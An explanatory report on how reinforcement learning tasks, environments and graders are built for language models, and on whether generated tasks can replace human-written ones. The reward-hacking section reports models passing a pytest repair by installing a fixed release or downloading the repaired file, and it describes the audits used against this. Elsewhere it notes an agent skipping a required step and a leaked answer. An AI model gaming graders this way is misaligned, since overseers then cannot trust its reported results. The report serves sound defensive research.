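# Human-written tasks for reinforcement learning, and whether generated data can replace them

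## How reinforcement learning uses tasks, environments and graders

Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a language model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The model tries a task, an automatic check scores the result, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Frontier laboratories need many tasks for this. Companies that sell training data, and some researchers, say that rich or creative tasks need a skilled human author, but other researchers report strong results from tasks that models and programs generated.

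Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a fixed budget buys either a few tasks built by hand or many generated by a program, and that each generated task teaches less and covers less ground. Since every task also uses expensive computing time, they predicted that laboratories would come to prefer the smaller, hand-built sets. Their company, Mechanize, sells hand-built software tasks, so the prediction is also a sales argument. Weights & Biases' *the startup powering the data behind agi*, a podcast with the supplier Surge AI, promises to explain why synthetic data is "often overrated". The case for generated tasks starts from the short supply of hand-built ones. Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, points out that hand-built collections for testing models hold a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which is enough to measure a model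 but far too few to train one. Both arguments could be right, since hand-built tasks could be too scarce for training even if each one teaches more.

Contractors used to contribute to training in simpler ways, by writing example answers or picking the better of two responses. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that such narrow, low-paid work was enough only while models still had to learn the basics. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the data supplier Mercor says demand moved from crowd workers to engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers as 2024 approached. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at start-ups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, trace the present wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems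 with checkable answers. Laboratories have since widened the range of tasks considerably.

### Environment, task and grader

A task consists of a prompt that gives the model a goal and a grader that scores its attempt. The environment is the setting in which the model acts, including any tools it can use. In one example from Barber and Denain, the environment is a code repository, the prompt is a request to fix a bug, and the grader is a set of tests that must pass afterwards. In another, the environment is a copy of the Airbnb website, the prompt is a request to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks the answer. A copied website or spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment commonly holds only one, because preparing another repository takes little work.

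*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a concept older than language models. It consists of a set of possible states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a rule for what the model observes, and a rule for the reward. Theorists therefore count the grader as part of the environment, though practitioners usually treat it as part of the task. AI Engineer's *RL environments & simulators* shows why the difference between the state and what the model observes matters in practice, using the example of a model that must look up a delivery date. The model can query the order system for the date, and the grader has a private copy of the answer. If that copy leaks into the start-up messages, the model can get full marks without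 looking anything up.

Unlike a fixed set of good examples, an environment responds to whatever the model tries. A recorded example shows only one course of action and its outcome, not what would have happened after a different command. Li and colleagues add that a fixed dataset has a fixed difficulty, so it is either too hard for a model or becomes too easy as the model improves.

### One training step

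The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a training run in which each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. Attempts averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. For the larger of Xiaomi's two models, producing the attempts accounted for 43.8% of the computing cost, updating the model for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%.

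A score means little by itself, since a pass on an easy task is no sign of unusually good work. Older methods handled this by training a second network to predict the score that the model could expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced with 64 attempts per question, drops the second network and compares each attempt with the others at the same task. The weight of an attempt, known in the literature as its advantage, is

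weight = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 2 of 8 attempts pass and 6 fail, with 1 point for a pass and 0 for a fail, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = +1.73, and each fail gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = −0.58. The two passes total +3.46 and the six fails total −3.46, so the values sum to zero across the group.

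The software now changes the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. It makes the tokens in the two passing attempts somewhat more probable and those in the six failing attempts somewhat less probable. The changes are proportional to the weights, and a cap limits the effect of any one update. All tokens in an attempt share the same weight because the grader gives a single score for the whole attempt, which may be a hundred thousand tokens long. If the model took a foolish detour on the way to a pass, the update reinforces the detour as well.

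Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list the weights for groups of 8 in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*. The last column below, calculated from their figures, adds up the weights of all the passes in the group.

| Passes out of 8 | Weight of each pass | Weight of each fail | All passes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
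| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

Rare successes and rare failures both get large weights. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias caused by dividing by the standard deviation, and some developers leave the division out. On most of its coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* only subtracts the mean. In the worked example, this would give +0.75 and −0.25, before a further adjustment for the quality of the passing solutions.

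### Why the pass rate matters

The top and bottom rows of the table matter most to anyone who writes tasks. When all 8 attempts pass or all 8 fail, every score equals the mean and every weight is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. The model learns nothing from such a group, but the developer still has to run the full set of attempts, as *ReToolSQL* (2026) notes. *ReToolSQL* deals with this by drawing 12 times as many prompts as a step requires, making 16 attempts at each, and keeping only groups with mixed results. Xiaomi also filters out groups whose attempts all pass or all fail.

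Under standard GRPO with plain pass-or-fail scores, a group of attempts that all pass or all fail teaches the model nothing. Some variants avoid this. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compares each score with a fixed reference instead of the group mean, so a pass always counts +1 and a fail −1, and even a group of failures pushes the model away from what it tried. For some coding tasks that the model already passes often, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by scores for the quality of the code and of the working method, which can separate attempts that all pass the tests. The standard setup is still the one to keep in mind when a supplier talks about difficulty.

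Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, all *G* attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − *p*) to the power *G*. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.98 to the power 64, or 27%, so the chance of at least one success is 73%. That chance rises to 92% with 128 attempts and falls to 28% with 16, the group size in Xiaomi's run. At a pass rate of 0.1%, 64 attempts produce at least one success only 6% of the time. The lowest usable pass rate therefore depends on how many attempts a laboratory is willing to run.

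A task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that such a task is acceptable only if another person has solved it without seeing the answer.

Zhang measures what a task can teach by *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a pass-or-fail score, where *p* is the pass rate. By this measure the ideal pass rate is 50%, which is above the minimum, and a task teaches nothing at 0% or 100%. The last column of the table also peaks at 50%. The pass rate depends on both the task and the model, so it changes as the model improves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, reasoning that the impossible ones become learnable later, and would drop a task at around 70%.

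A human author has to guess where the model's limits lie, and the guess is often wrong. On a page for job applicants, Mechanize warns that a newcomer's first task ideas will probably be too easy and advises making them ten times harder. A generating system can test its candidate tasks on the current model and keep those with pass rates in the useful range. But a pass rate in that range doesn't guarantee that the task is worth learning or that its grader is correct.

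### When the score is wrong

Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task was meant to require. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a model that had to repair a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool. The model installed a newer release, in which the maintainers had already fixed the bug, and read the solution there, and the tests passed. In other attempts, models downloaded the repaired file or read the public discussion of the original fix.

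GRPO gives a false pass more weight on hard tasks, where few other attempts pass. If 7 of 8 attempts fail and the eighth passes by exploiting a loophole, that attempt gets a weight of +2.65. If it is the only pass in a group of 64, its weight is +7.9. A single false pass therefore does the most harm on tasks at the edge of what a model can do, which are the tasks suppliers most want to sell. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality.

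To guard against hacks, Xiaomi's engineers deleted later versions of the code from each environment, cut off the network, and used a separate "hack agent" to look for remaining loopholes. The agent found many that nobody had seen in training. The engineers fixed them and repeated the search until the agent found none. During the training run, a grader set the score of every confirmed hack to zero. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout, though this counts only the hacks that the auditing caught.

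Graders also sometimes reject correct solutions. Mechanize describes a grader that looked for a particular parameter name the model had no way of knowing, so a sound solution could fail. This misleads training too, because the update pushes the model away from correct work. The company reports that ideas and first drafts of graders are usually the easy part, and that most of the effort goes into making the grader robust and fair.

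### Which parts a person or a model can supply

A person or software has to provide the environment, its starting data, the prompt and the grader. Many tasks also have a reference answer, which the grader compares with the attempt or which the grader's author used to test the grader. A demonstration, a recorded successful attempt, is optional, but developers often train a model on demonstrations before reinforcement learning so that it succeeds at least sometimes. Demonstrations may come from a person or a stronger model.

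A task's prompt, environment and grader can come from different sources. Xiaomi gathered real coding requests from its employees and had models write the tests. It also took changes that programmers had made to real projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. If a programmer had fully described the problem, that description became the prompt; otherwise, a model wrote one from the finished change. For office work, models built imitations of software and filled them with files, some of them real, and new prompts started from a list of common professional tasks. Xiaomi also bought tasks from outside vendors. For security tasks, it used records of confirmed bugs, and a program produced both the prompt and the grader from the same crash report, so the two were very unlikely to conflict.

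Tasks range from fully human-written to fully synthetic, and few are at either extreme. Mechanize is near the human end. It makes one engineer responsible for each task from the idea to the last quality check, typically for about a week. The engineer spends most of that time directing coding agents, which write the code and tests and read through other agents' attempts, because, the company says, "humans writing code is too slow". Buyers who want human work may also get a mixture without having chosen it. A researcher asked Barber and Denain how anyone makes sure that contractors are not "just using LLMs".

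Systems further along the scale start from seed material, the human-made input to a generator. Zhang describes SWE-smith, which takes a working code repository and alters it until a test that used to pass fails. The broken program is the task and the old test is the grader. A model or a program introduced the fault, but people wrote the software and decided what counts as working. Other generators start from tool manuals or short scenario descriptions, and ClawEnvKit, at the far end of the scale, needs only one request in ordinary language. Using less seed material makes tasks easier to produce in bulk but harder to keep realistic.

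Comparisons between generated and human-written tasks are hard to interpret without knowing which parts of the task the model generated. Writing prompts around a test suite that programmers wrote for their own use is far easier than also having to decide what counts as good work.

### Kinds of task

The balance varies with the kind of work. The entries in the last column are inferences from how each kind of task is scored.

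| Kind of task | Plain example | Usual grader | Hardest part to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Count the ways to seat six guests so that two of them never sit together | Comparison with a stored answer | A new problem of the right difficulty with a certainly correct answer |
| Software | Repair a bug in a code repository | Tests, sometimes with a rubric for code quality | Tests that pass every sound solution and fail the rest |
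| Office workflows | Process a customer's return under a written refund policy | Check of the final database, often with a rubric | A consistent, lifelike environment |
| Professional documents | Write a memo on the risks in a lease from a folder of papers | Model judge with a rubric | A rubric that captures what an expert would look for |
| Creative writing | Write a short story about a family secret | Model judge, or comparison between attempts | A standard of quality that deserves trust |

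A rubric is a list of separate criteria, each of which an answer either meets or does not. A model judge is a language model that does the grading. Further down the table, grading depends less on calculation and more on judgement, with office workflows in the middle. A program can check whether a refund reached the database, but this can miss skipped steps. AI Engineer points to τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which an agent could pass on the final state of the database even though it had skipped a required confirmation with the customer. Rubrics can cover such omissions, which is one reason Surge AI had experts write them for its simulated customer-support company, the subject of *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026).

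Zhang sees a general trade-off between how easy tasks are to write and how easy they are to grade. Good tasks with easily checked outcomes tend to be hard to construct, because each needs a clean end state. Creative writing is the extreme case of a prompt that is easy to write but hard to grade. Asking for a story takes seconds, but the request gives a grader almost no basis for distinguishing a good story from a dull one.

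GRPO relaxes the demand a little because it uses only differences within a group. A grader doesn't have to score work accurately in absolute terms if it can pick out the better of 16 attempts. Xiaomi relied on this for open-ended visual design, part of a category that made up 13% of its training tasks. Rubrics first checked that a website ran, followed the instructions and had a sound layout. A judge then compared all the attempts at the same prompt and picked out the clearly stronger and weaker ones. It is less certain that a judge can do this for poems. Data companies commonly check quality by seeing whether several people give the same verdict, and in the Weights & Biases podcast Surge AI names poetry among the fields where that check fails.

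## The case in theory for and against human-written tasks

The view that skilled people must write training tasks has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that models cannot generate certain tasks at all, no matter how much anyone spends. The weak version is that models can generate them, but that human-written tasks are currently better value for money. The weak version depends on prices and on current models, so even if it is true now, it could be false next year.

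Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, comes closest to making the strong claim. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* says the company grew out of the idea that people will stay necessary however AI research advances. In Lenny's Podcast's *The $1B Al company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025), the host asked Chen whether models would ever stop needing human experts. Chen said they wouldn't before artificial general intelligence, "almost like by definition", because until then models still have something to learn. But that doesn't mean people have to teach it to them. His remarks about customers support only the weak claim. According to BriefRead's *No Priors Ep. 124*, a summary of a July 2025 interview, he said many customers find only a small percentage of synthetic data useful. *Lessons from Edwin Chen of Surge AI* adds that some customers got more from a small, curated set of human data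 than from millions of synthetic examples, though Chen acknowledges that synthetic data helps with some tasks.

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said at a Sequoia Capital event that "only humans can measure the frontier in most domains". He made exceptions for mathematics, some code, some cybersecurity, and tasks that a stronger model writes for a weaker one. He also said that models do much of the work of filling environments with files and messages. His strong claim therefore applies only to writing tasks and graders for the most capable models.

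The founders of Mechanize hold the weak claim. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that further progress would take full-time specialists who spend months giving careful attention to an environment. But Mechanize also tells job applicants that AI already does part of the work of creating tasks and will do more, which would make little sense if no model could do the work.

All three companies sell what they say is scarce. Chen puts Surge AI's annual revenue at over $1 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and wrote that AI is "only as useful as the human expertise behind it". In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Mechanize warns of a severe shortage of realistic environments and says its immediate goal is to end it. Vendors also argue for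 generated data. *Synthetic data is all you need for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) appeared on the blog of Tonic.ai, which sells synthetic data. These commercial interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the arguments have to be judged on their merits, not on the authority of the people making them.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Language models learn mainly from text, and experts leave much of what they know out of their writing. An experienced engineer may sense that a system will fail under heavy use without being able to cite a rule. Besiroglu and colleagues call experts' tacit knowledge, skills and experience the bottleneck to further progress. They give the example of infrastructure engineers, who must build systems that survive faults, resist attack and grow with demand. They say the coding tools of mid-2025 fell short at this work because their training had mostly rewarded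 code that passed simple tests.

Hiring an expert doesn't by itself get the expert's knowledge into a task, because a grader has to be explicit. An engineer who can't say what is wrong with a design can't write a test or rubric that checks for it. But experts can often recognize bad work that they couldn't have described in advance, and a supplier can use this to improve a rubric. Foody described how Mercor runs ten attempts at a task, scores them with the draft rubric, and has people and software check whether the scores fit the goal. A score that looks wrong to a lawyer can reveal a criterion the lawyer had never thought to state.

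Experts' tacit knowledge also shows in their ordinary work. Every's *Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (2026) describes an attempt to train an AI copy editor on the past suggestions of one editor, Kate Lee, with 30,027 edits as evidence. Lee did not have to write tasks or explain her rules. If this kind of training succeeds, laboratories will still need experts' work but may not need experts to write tasks.

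Mechanize's hiring seems to conflict with its argument. Its job advertisement, *Junior Software Engineer*, invites applications from people about to graduate or with up to two years' experience. Senior colleagues may supply the deep expertise when they review the tasks, or the scarce knowledge may be mostly about models. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of coding agents might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of what models can do. A recent graduate can have that skill. In principle, a program could also find those limits by running thousands of attempts and recording where they fail.

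### Criteria that the model does not grasp

Foody's main argument is that when a model makes a mistake in a slide deck, it usually can't detect it, so asking the model to write the grading rubric is like asking students to mark their own homework. His example was Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. He said that if a laboratory had Fable write the criteria for training Fable, perhaps half would be right and half wrong, and that much noise would make training unworkable. He gave that estimate as an impression, but researchers can measure how often model-written criteria are wrong.

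Chen makes a similar point about a request for an eight-line poem about the moon. Checking for eight lines and the word "moon" is easy, but Chen wants to reward imagery, surprise and emotional force. A model that cannot recognize these qualities will tend to rely on what it can count.

The argument doesn't apply to the many tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. People who couldn't solve a sudoku can still check a completed one. A generator can also start from the answer. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers and set the task of factoring the product, so the answer is certain without any factoring. Similarly, a generator can break a working program and set the task of repairing it. In other cases, the generator has information that the model attempting the task lacks, such as how a court eventually ruled in a dispute.

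A model's level of ability also varies from one attempt to the next. Foody himself said that in the ideal training task, a model fails on a single attempt but succeeds once or twice in sixteen. The grader then only has to tell the good attempts from the bad.

The argument still holds where recognizing a fault takes the same understanding as avoiding it. Suppose a model reviews a lease and overlooks a clause that lets the landlord end it early. If the same model writes the rubric for that task, it is likely to leave the clause out. An attempt that misses the clause then loses no marks for it, so training never corrects the error. More attempts don't help, because the rubric has the same omission as the attempts.

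Foody (2025), in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, uses an example from Mercor to argue that people will not run out of such faults to find. Mercor had 100 people looking for mistakes by a leading AI agent and writing rubrics for them. At first everyone could make it fail, but six months later only 20 could. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and set work that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 were useful again. Foody concludes that people must create tests and training for as long as they can do things that agents cannot. The example shows that a fixed kind of task becomes less useful over time and that harder kinds can replace it. But Mercor did not report having a model look for the same mistakes, so the example doesn't show that only people could have found them. A generating system could also make tasks longer and provide more tools.

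### Tasks that cluster around the typical

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and developers often set it to favor the more likely ones. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that this skews the output toward common cases, even if the model has learned the true distribution perfectly. A generator asked for a thousand customer complaints may write many about late parcels and none about a parcel that arrived twice.

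Stanford HumanLM's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* shows the effect with a real Reddit post that asks whether social media and politics are ruining people's lives. A model asked to comment replied that social media is fine if used consciously but can destroy one's peace of mind. The model could evidently have argued either side, but it blended the two into one balanced answer. An agent trained only with simulated customers who respond this way would be poorly prepared for an angry customer.

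A developer can push a generator away from typical output by feeding it varied seed material. Researchers at Microsoft did this with SynthLLM, a system that draws questions from the large collections of web documents used to train language models. Earlier methods started from a small number of hand-labeled examples, which the researchers blamed for the lack of variety. So people can be the source of the narrowness, and a few experts working from the same instructions might well repeat themselves too. Researchers have measured how repetitive generated text is, but the relevant comparison is with the human-written set a laboratory could afford.

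### Knowing which tasks matter

A task can be solvable, correctly graded and unusual, but still not be something anyone needs done. A researcher told Barber and Denain that building good tasks takes a sense of "how people are actually using these tools". In Foody's example of how practitioners supply this, lawyers from large firms write up a scenario from a real project and outline the folder of messages and files that would go with it, including the file sizes. Models then help fill the folder.

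Chen gives the example of a salesperson who works across a customer database, email, a chat program, spreadsheets and slides. According to BriefRead's summary, a simulated version needs thousands of chat messages and hundreds of emails that agree with one another, and software cannot easily generate them. The word "easily" leaves open that software could generate them with enough effort and money. A program can also partly check consistency, for instance by comparing every price mentioned in an email with the price in the database. It is harder to check whether a real sales team would have had these conversations.

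Foody also said that existing tests largely leave out dealing with other people. Most people he asks say it makes up 60 or 70% of their job, but he guesses that only about 1% of tests measure how well models do it. Both numbers are informal, but people who work in an office readily notice a gap like this, and a generator that starts from existing tests would reproduce it.

However, records of how practitioners use software also show what matters to them, without their having to write tasks. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from its users' data. Such records are biased too, because they show what people ask of today's models and miss the work that nobody yet thinks of giving them, which may be what a laboratory most wants to teach.

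Tacit knowledge and a sense of what matters are good reasons to involve people somewhere in the process, but recorded work can supply part of both. The strong claim rests mainly on the argument about criteria, which fails wherever something other than the model's own judgement can check the answer.

### Where new information comes from

*Synthetic Data*, an online introduction to the subject, states the underlying worry simply: a model can only generate from what it already knows. Information theory has an exact version, called the data processing inequality. Let *W* stand for the facts about the world, *M* for the trained model and *T* for the tasks it generates with no other input. Write *I*(*A*; *B*) for the information that *A* and *B* share, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Since *W* can affect *T* only through *M*,

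*I*(*W*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *M*)

Tasks written by a model cannot contain more information about the world than the model does. If the model misunderstands how a hospital schedules its operating rooms, its scheduling tasks will be wrong too, no matter how many it writes.

The inequality assumes that the model works alone, but systems that generate data seldom use only a model. They can also run code, open real files, query a database or apply the rules of a game. If *E* stands for all of these outside sources, the limit rises to *I*(*W*; *M*, *E*), the information in the model and the sources together. For example, if a model predicts that a function will return 12 but running it returns 13, the system has gained information that was not in the model. *Synthetic Data* also concludes that generated data works when a test suite, a signal from the real world or a stronger model checks the generator's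 output.

The inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. By its measure, the number 2,021 already contains its factors, 43 and 47, because the number determines them. But someone who knows the number may not know the factors, and finding them is progress. Similarly, all the theorems of geometry follow from a handful of axioms, but students who have memorized the axioms still have plenty to learn. A model that works out what its rules imply and then trains on the results can get better without being given any new facts.

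Reinforcement learning already depends on generated data. Foody calls it "a bet on synthetic data" because the model learns from its own attempts. Each attempt's score carries little information. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, so 25,000 attempts, about what Xiaomi used in one training step, provide at most about 3 kilobytes. A rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria can give 21 different totals, or at most 4.4 bits per attempt. Scoring is therefore a slow way to teach a model facts, such as the contents of a statute. It is better suited to teaching a model which of the things it can already do are worth doing, and for that purpose an accurate score matters more than a detailed one.

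### AlphaGo Zero and the limits of human data

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero is the usual example of learning without human data. It received the rules of Go but no human games, began with random moves and improved by playing against itself. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In effect, every game was a generated task. It could be graded without error because the rules determine who wins, and the pass rate stayed near the ideal 50% because the program always played an opponent of equal strength.

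Besiroglu and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from AlphaGo Zero. They write that it used more computing power than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and "could only play Go", whereas GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. They attribute the difference mainly to training data. This is a fair warning about generated tasks, because a model gets good at what its environments reward, and flawless practice in one environment may not improve its performance in others.

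But the comparison doesn't show that experts have to write tasks. GPT-3 got its breadth from text that people had written for each other, not as exercises for a model, and nobody wrote a grader for it. The example supports using broad human material, which could just as well serve as seeds for a generator. It also matters that Go has a complete set of rules for deciding who won, while legal advice does not. Besiroglu and colleagues note that a simple scoring script cannot tell whether an AI would make an effective lawyer.

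David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, go further in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), arguing that human data itself is the limit. In mathematics, coding and science, they say, models have nearly used up what they can learn from it, and it doesn't contain new theorems or technologies that no one has thought of yet. They want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measured consequences, such as a person's resting heart rate for a health assistant. If the reward instead depends on an expert's opinion of an action before seeing its consequences, they argue, the agent can never discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated around 100 million more,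 using software that checks proofs.

On this view, an expert's rubric helps at first but later limits what the model can learn. Foody's worry about graders that know less than a good answer requires will apply to the experts themselves once models surpass them.

The suppliers do not reject the vision. Foody's 2025 essay borrows the phrase "era of experience" and concludes that people will have to build the environments. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* finds Mechanize's approach close to Sutton's thinking, and reports that the company appeals to his "bitter lesson" that methods relying on data and computing power eventually beat hand-designed ones. Building each task by hand looks like the kind of method that should lose under that lesson. Mechanize can answer that the lesson concerns algorithms and that something still has to supply the experience.

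The two sides differ over how soon and how easily consequences can be measured. A program runs or crashes within seconds, while the harm from a badly drafted contract may take ten years to appear, and then only if somebody sues. Besiroglu and colleagues accept that AI may one day learn from trial and error in the real world, and propose custom-built environments as a substitute until then. For work with slow or hidden consequences, an expert's opinion may be the best signal available, even with the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe.

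### How good the checker has to be

A generator doesn't need to be reliable if a checker can throw out its failures. A task is sound if a model can solve it and its grader accepts good work and rejects bad. Suppose 10% of generated tasks are sound, and a checker accepts 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 tasks, it accepts 90 of the 100 sound ones and 45 of the 900 unsound ones, so 90 of the 135 accepted tasks, or 67%, are sound.

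Now let the checker accept 30% of the unsound tasks. It keeps the same 90 sound tasks but also 270 bad ones, so only 90 ÷ 360, or 25%, are sound. The generator hasn't changed at all. In general,

odds that an accepted task is sound = odds before checking × (share of sound tasks accepted ÷ share of unsound tasks accepted)

The odds start at 1 to 9. The better checker multiplies them by 18, which gives 2 to 1, and the worse one by 3, which gives 1 to 3. The same formula gives the results for other generators:

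| Generated tasks that are sound | Accepted tasks that are sound, if the checker passes 5% of unsound ones | Accepted tasks that are sound, if it passes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 3% |
| 10% | 67% | 25% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% |

Generating more tasks doesn't change these percentages, because the number of bad tasks grows in proportion to the number of sound ones. A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would raise the 67% to 97% and the 25% to 50%. But two checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent. If the model can't tell that the clause in the lease matters, it will probably approve the faulty rubric both times.

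Most of the theoretical dispute is therefore about how reliable the checker is. When a program can run the solution, a low rate of false acceptance is realistic, and even a poor generator becomes useful. The suppliers have a good case when the only checker is a model with the same blind spots as the generator. Testing each task on the current model removes impossible tasks but not those with a loophole, because a task looks hard but learnable if the model finds the loophole in a few of its attempts.

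A person can also check tasks instead of writing them. With the worse checker, a reviewer has to examine four accepted tasks to find one that is sound. Mechanize takes about a week, or 40 working hours, per task, so generation would save expert time if each review took less than ten hours and the two kinds of task were equally useful. With the better checker, the limit is nearly 27 hours. Since quality assurance takes most of Mechanize's week, ten hours may not be much time to review a complex task. Neither a human nor an automatic checker can judge whether a sound task is worth training on without being told what matters.

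### Model collapse

People who distrust generated data often cite model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models degenerate when trained repeatedly on model-generated data. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarizes the result as a loss of the original distribution's tails, meaning its rare cases. In the procedure described in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the first model learns from human data, and each later model learns only from the output of the one before it.

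Chance alone can start the process. Suppose 1 in 1,000 sentences in the data is of a certain kind, and each model trains on a sample of 1,000 sentences. The chance that the sample contains none of that kind is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 37%. The next model then has no examples to learn from and will hardly ever produce such a sentence, so the models trained on its output will have few or none to learn from either. Favoring likely output speeds up the loss. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites proofs that if generated samples replace all the training data in every round, the variance of what the models learn must shrink toward zero, however large the models are.

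Replacing all the data is an extreme assumption. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) separates this fully synthetic case from one in which each round mixes real and generated data, and examines whether keeping some of the original data is enough to avoid collapse. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which adding generated data to the existing data, instead of replacing it, prevented complete collapse. The example shows why. After nine equal batches of generated sentences are added, the original batch is still a tenth of the pool, so the rare kind cannot fall below 1 in 10,000. But that is a tenth of its original share, and a model may learn it badly. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse* therefore tries to forecast when coverage of rare cases will drop below a chosen level, which can happen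 well short of complete collapse.

Developers now mix real and generated text on a very large scale. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes a training set for Arcee AI's Trinity models that contains more than 10 trillion generated tokens and 10 trillion tokens of selected web text. DatologyAI has a commercial interest because it sells this kind of data preparation, but developers would probably not train at this scale on a mixture they expected to ruin the model.

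Filtering is the other common reply, but its effect depends on the filter. A checker that removes errors adds outside information and can stop errors from building up, while one that selects familiar-looking material makes the narrowing worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* treats biased selection as a cause of collapse in its own right.

These results apply only loosely to generated tasks. Each model in the collapse experiments learns to imitate the text it receives, whereas a model in reinforcement learning does not learn to imitate the task, and its score may come from running a program. It can still learn to fix bugs from a thousand dull bug reports with accurate tests. There is often no feedback loop either, because a developer can generate tasks once, from real code, without training the generator on its own tasks.

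The loss of rare cases does carry over, and it can happen in a single round. If a generator never writes a task about a parcel that arrived twice, the model gets no practice with one. A filter can make the loss worse. Suppose 5% of the sound tasks are unusual, and the checker accepts 90% of the ordinary ones but only 45% of the unusual ones, which look like mistakes to it. The unusual share then falls to 2.6% after one pass. A developer could compensate by keeping a stock of human-written tasks for rare cases, much as the accumulation studies kept the original data, or by taking seed material from records of real work, which include double deliveries.

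## Tests of graders written by experts and by models

The argument for human authors is strongest where no program can check the work and a model has to judge it against a rubric. Foody guessed that about half the criteria a leading model wrote for its own training would be wrong. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest available test of that guess. It counts the mistakes the same judge makes when using rubrics from different authors.

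### One judge with three kinds of help

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers to the same request, with a label recording which answer in each pair people preferred. About 37% of the requests are general chat, 24% are coding and 24% are science or mathematics. The rest test safety and the ability to follow detailed instructions.

Nine annotators, a mix of practitioners and doctoral students, wrote the rubrics. Two of them drafted criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts into a list of two to ten yes-or-no questions. Many criteria cover unstated needs. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks even if nobody asks for them.

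Each judge then chose which answer was better with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the human rubric. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Human rubric | Its own rubric | No rubric | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 40.2% | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 51.5% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 52.0% | 28.3 |
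| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 38.8% | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 56.4% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 56.9% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 57.3% | 22.1 |

GPT-5.1 gained 3 points from its own rubric and 31 from the human-written one. The gap between the two kinds of rubric is nearly as wide for the strong models as for GPT-4o-mini, which is small and much older.

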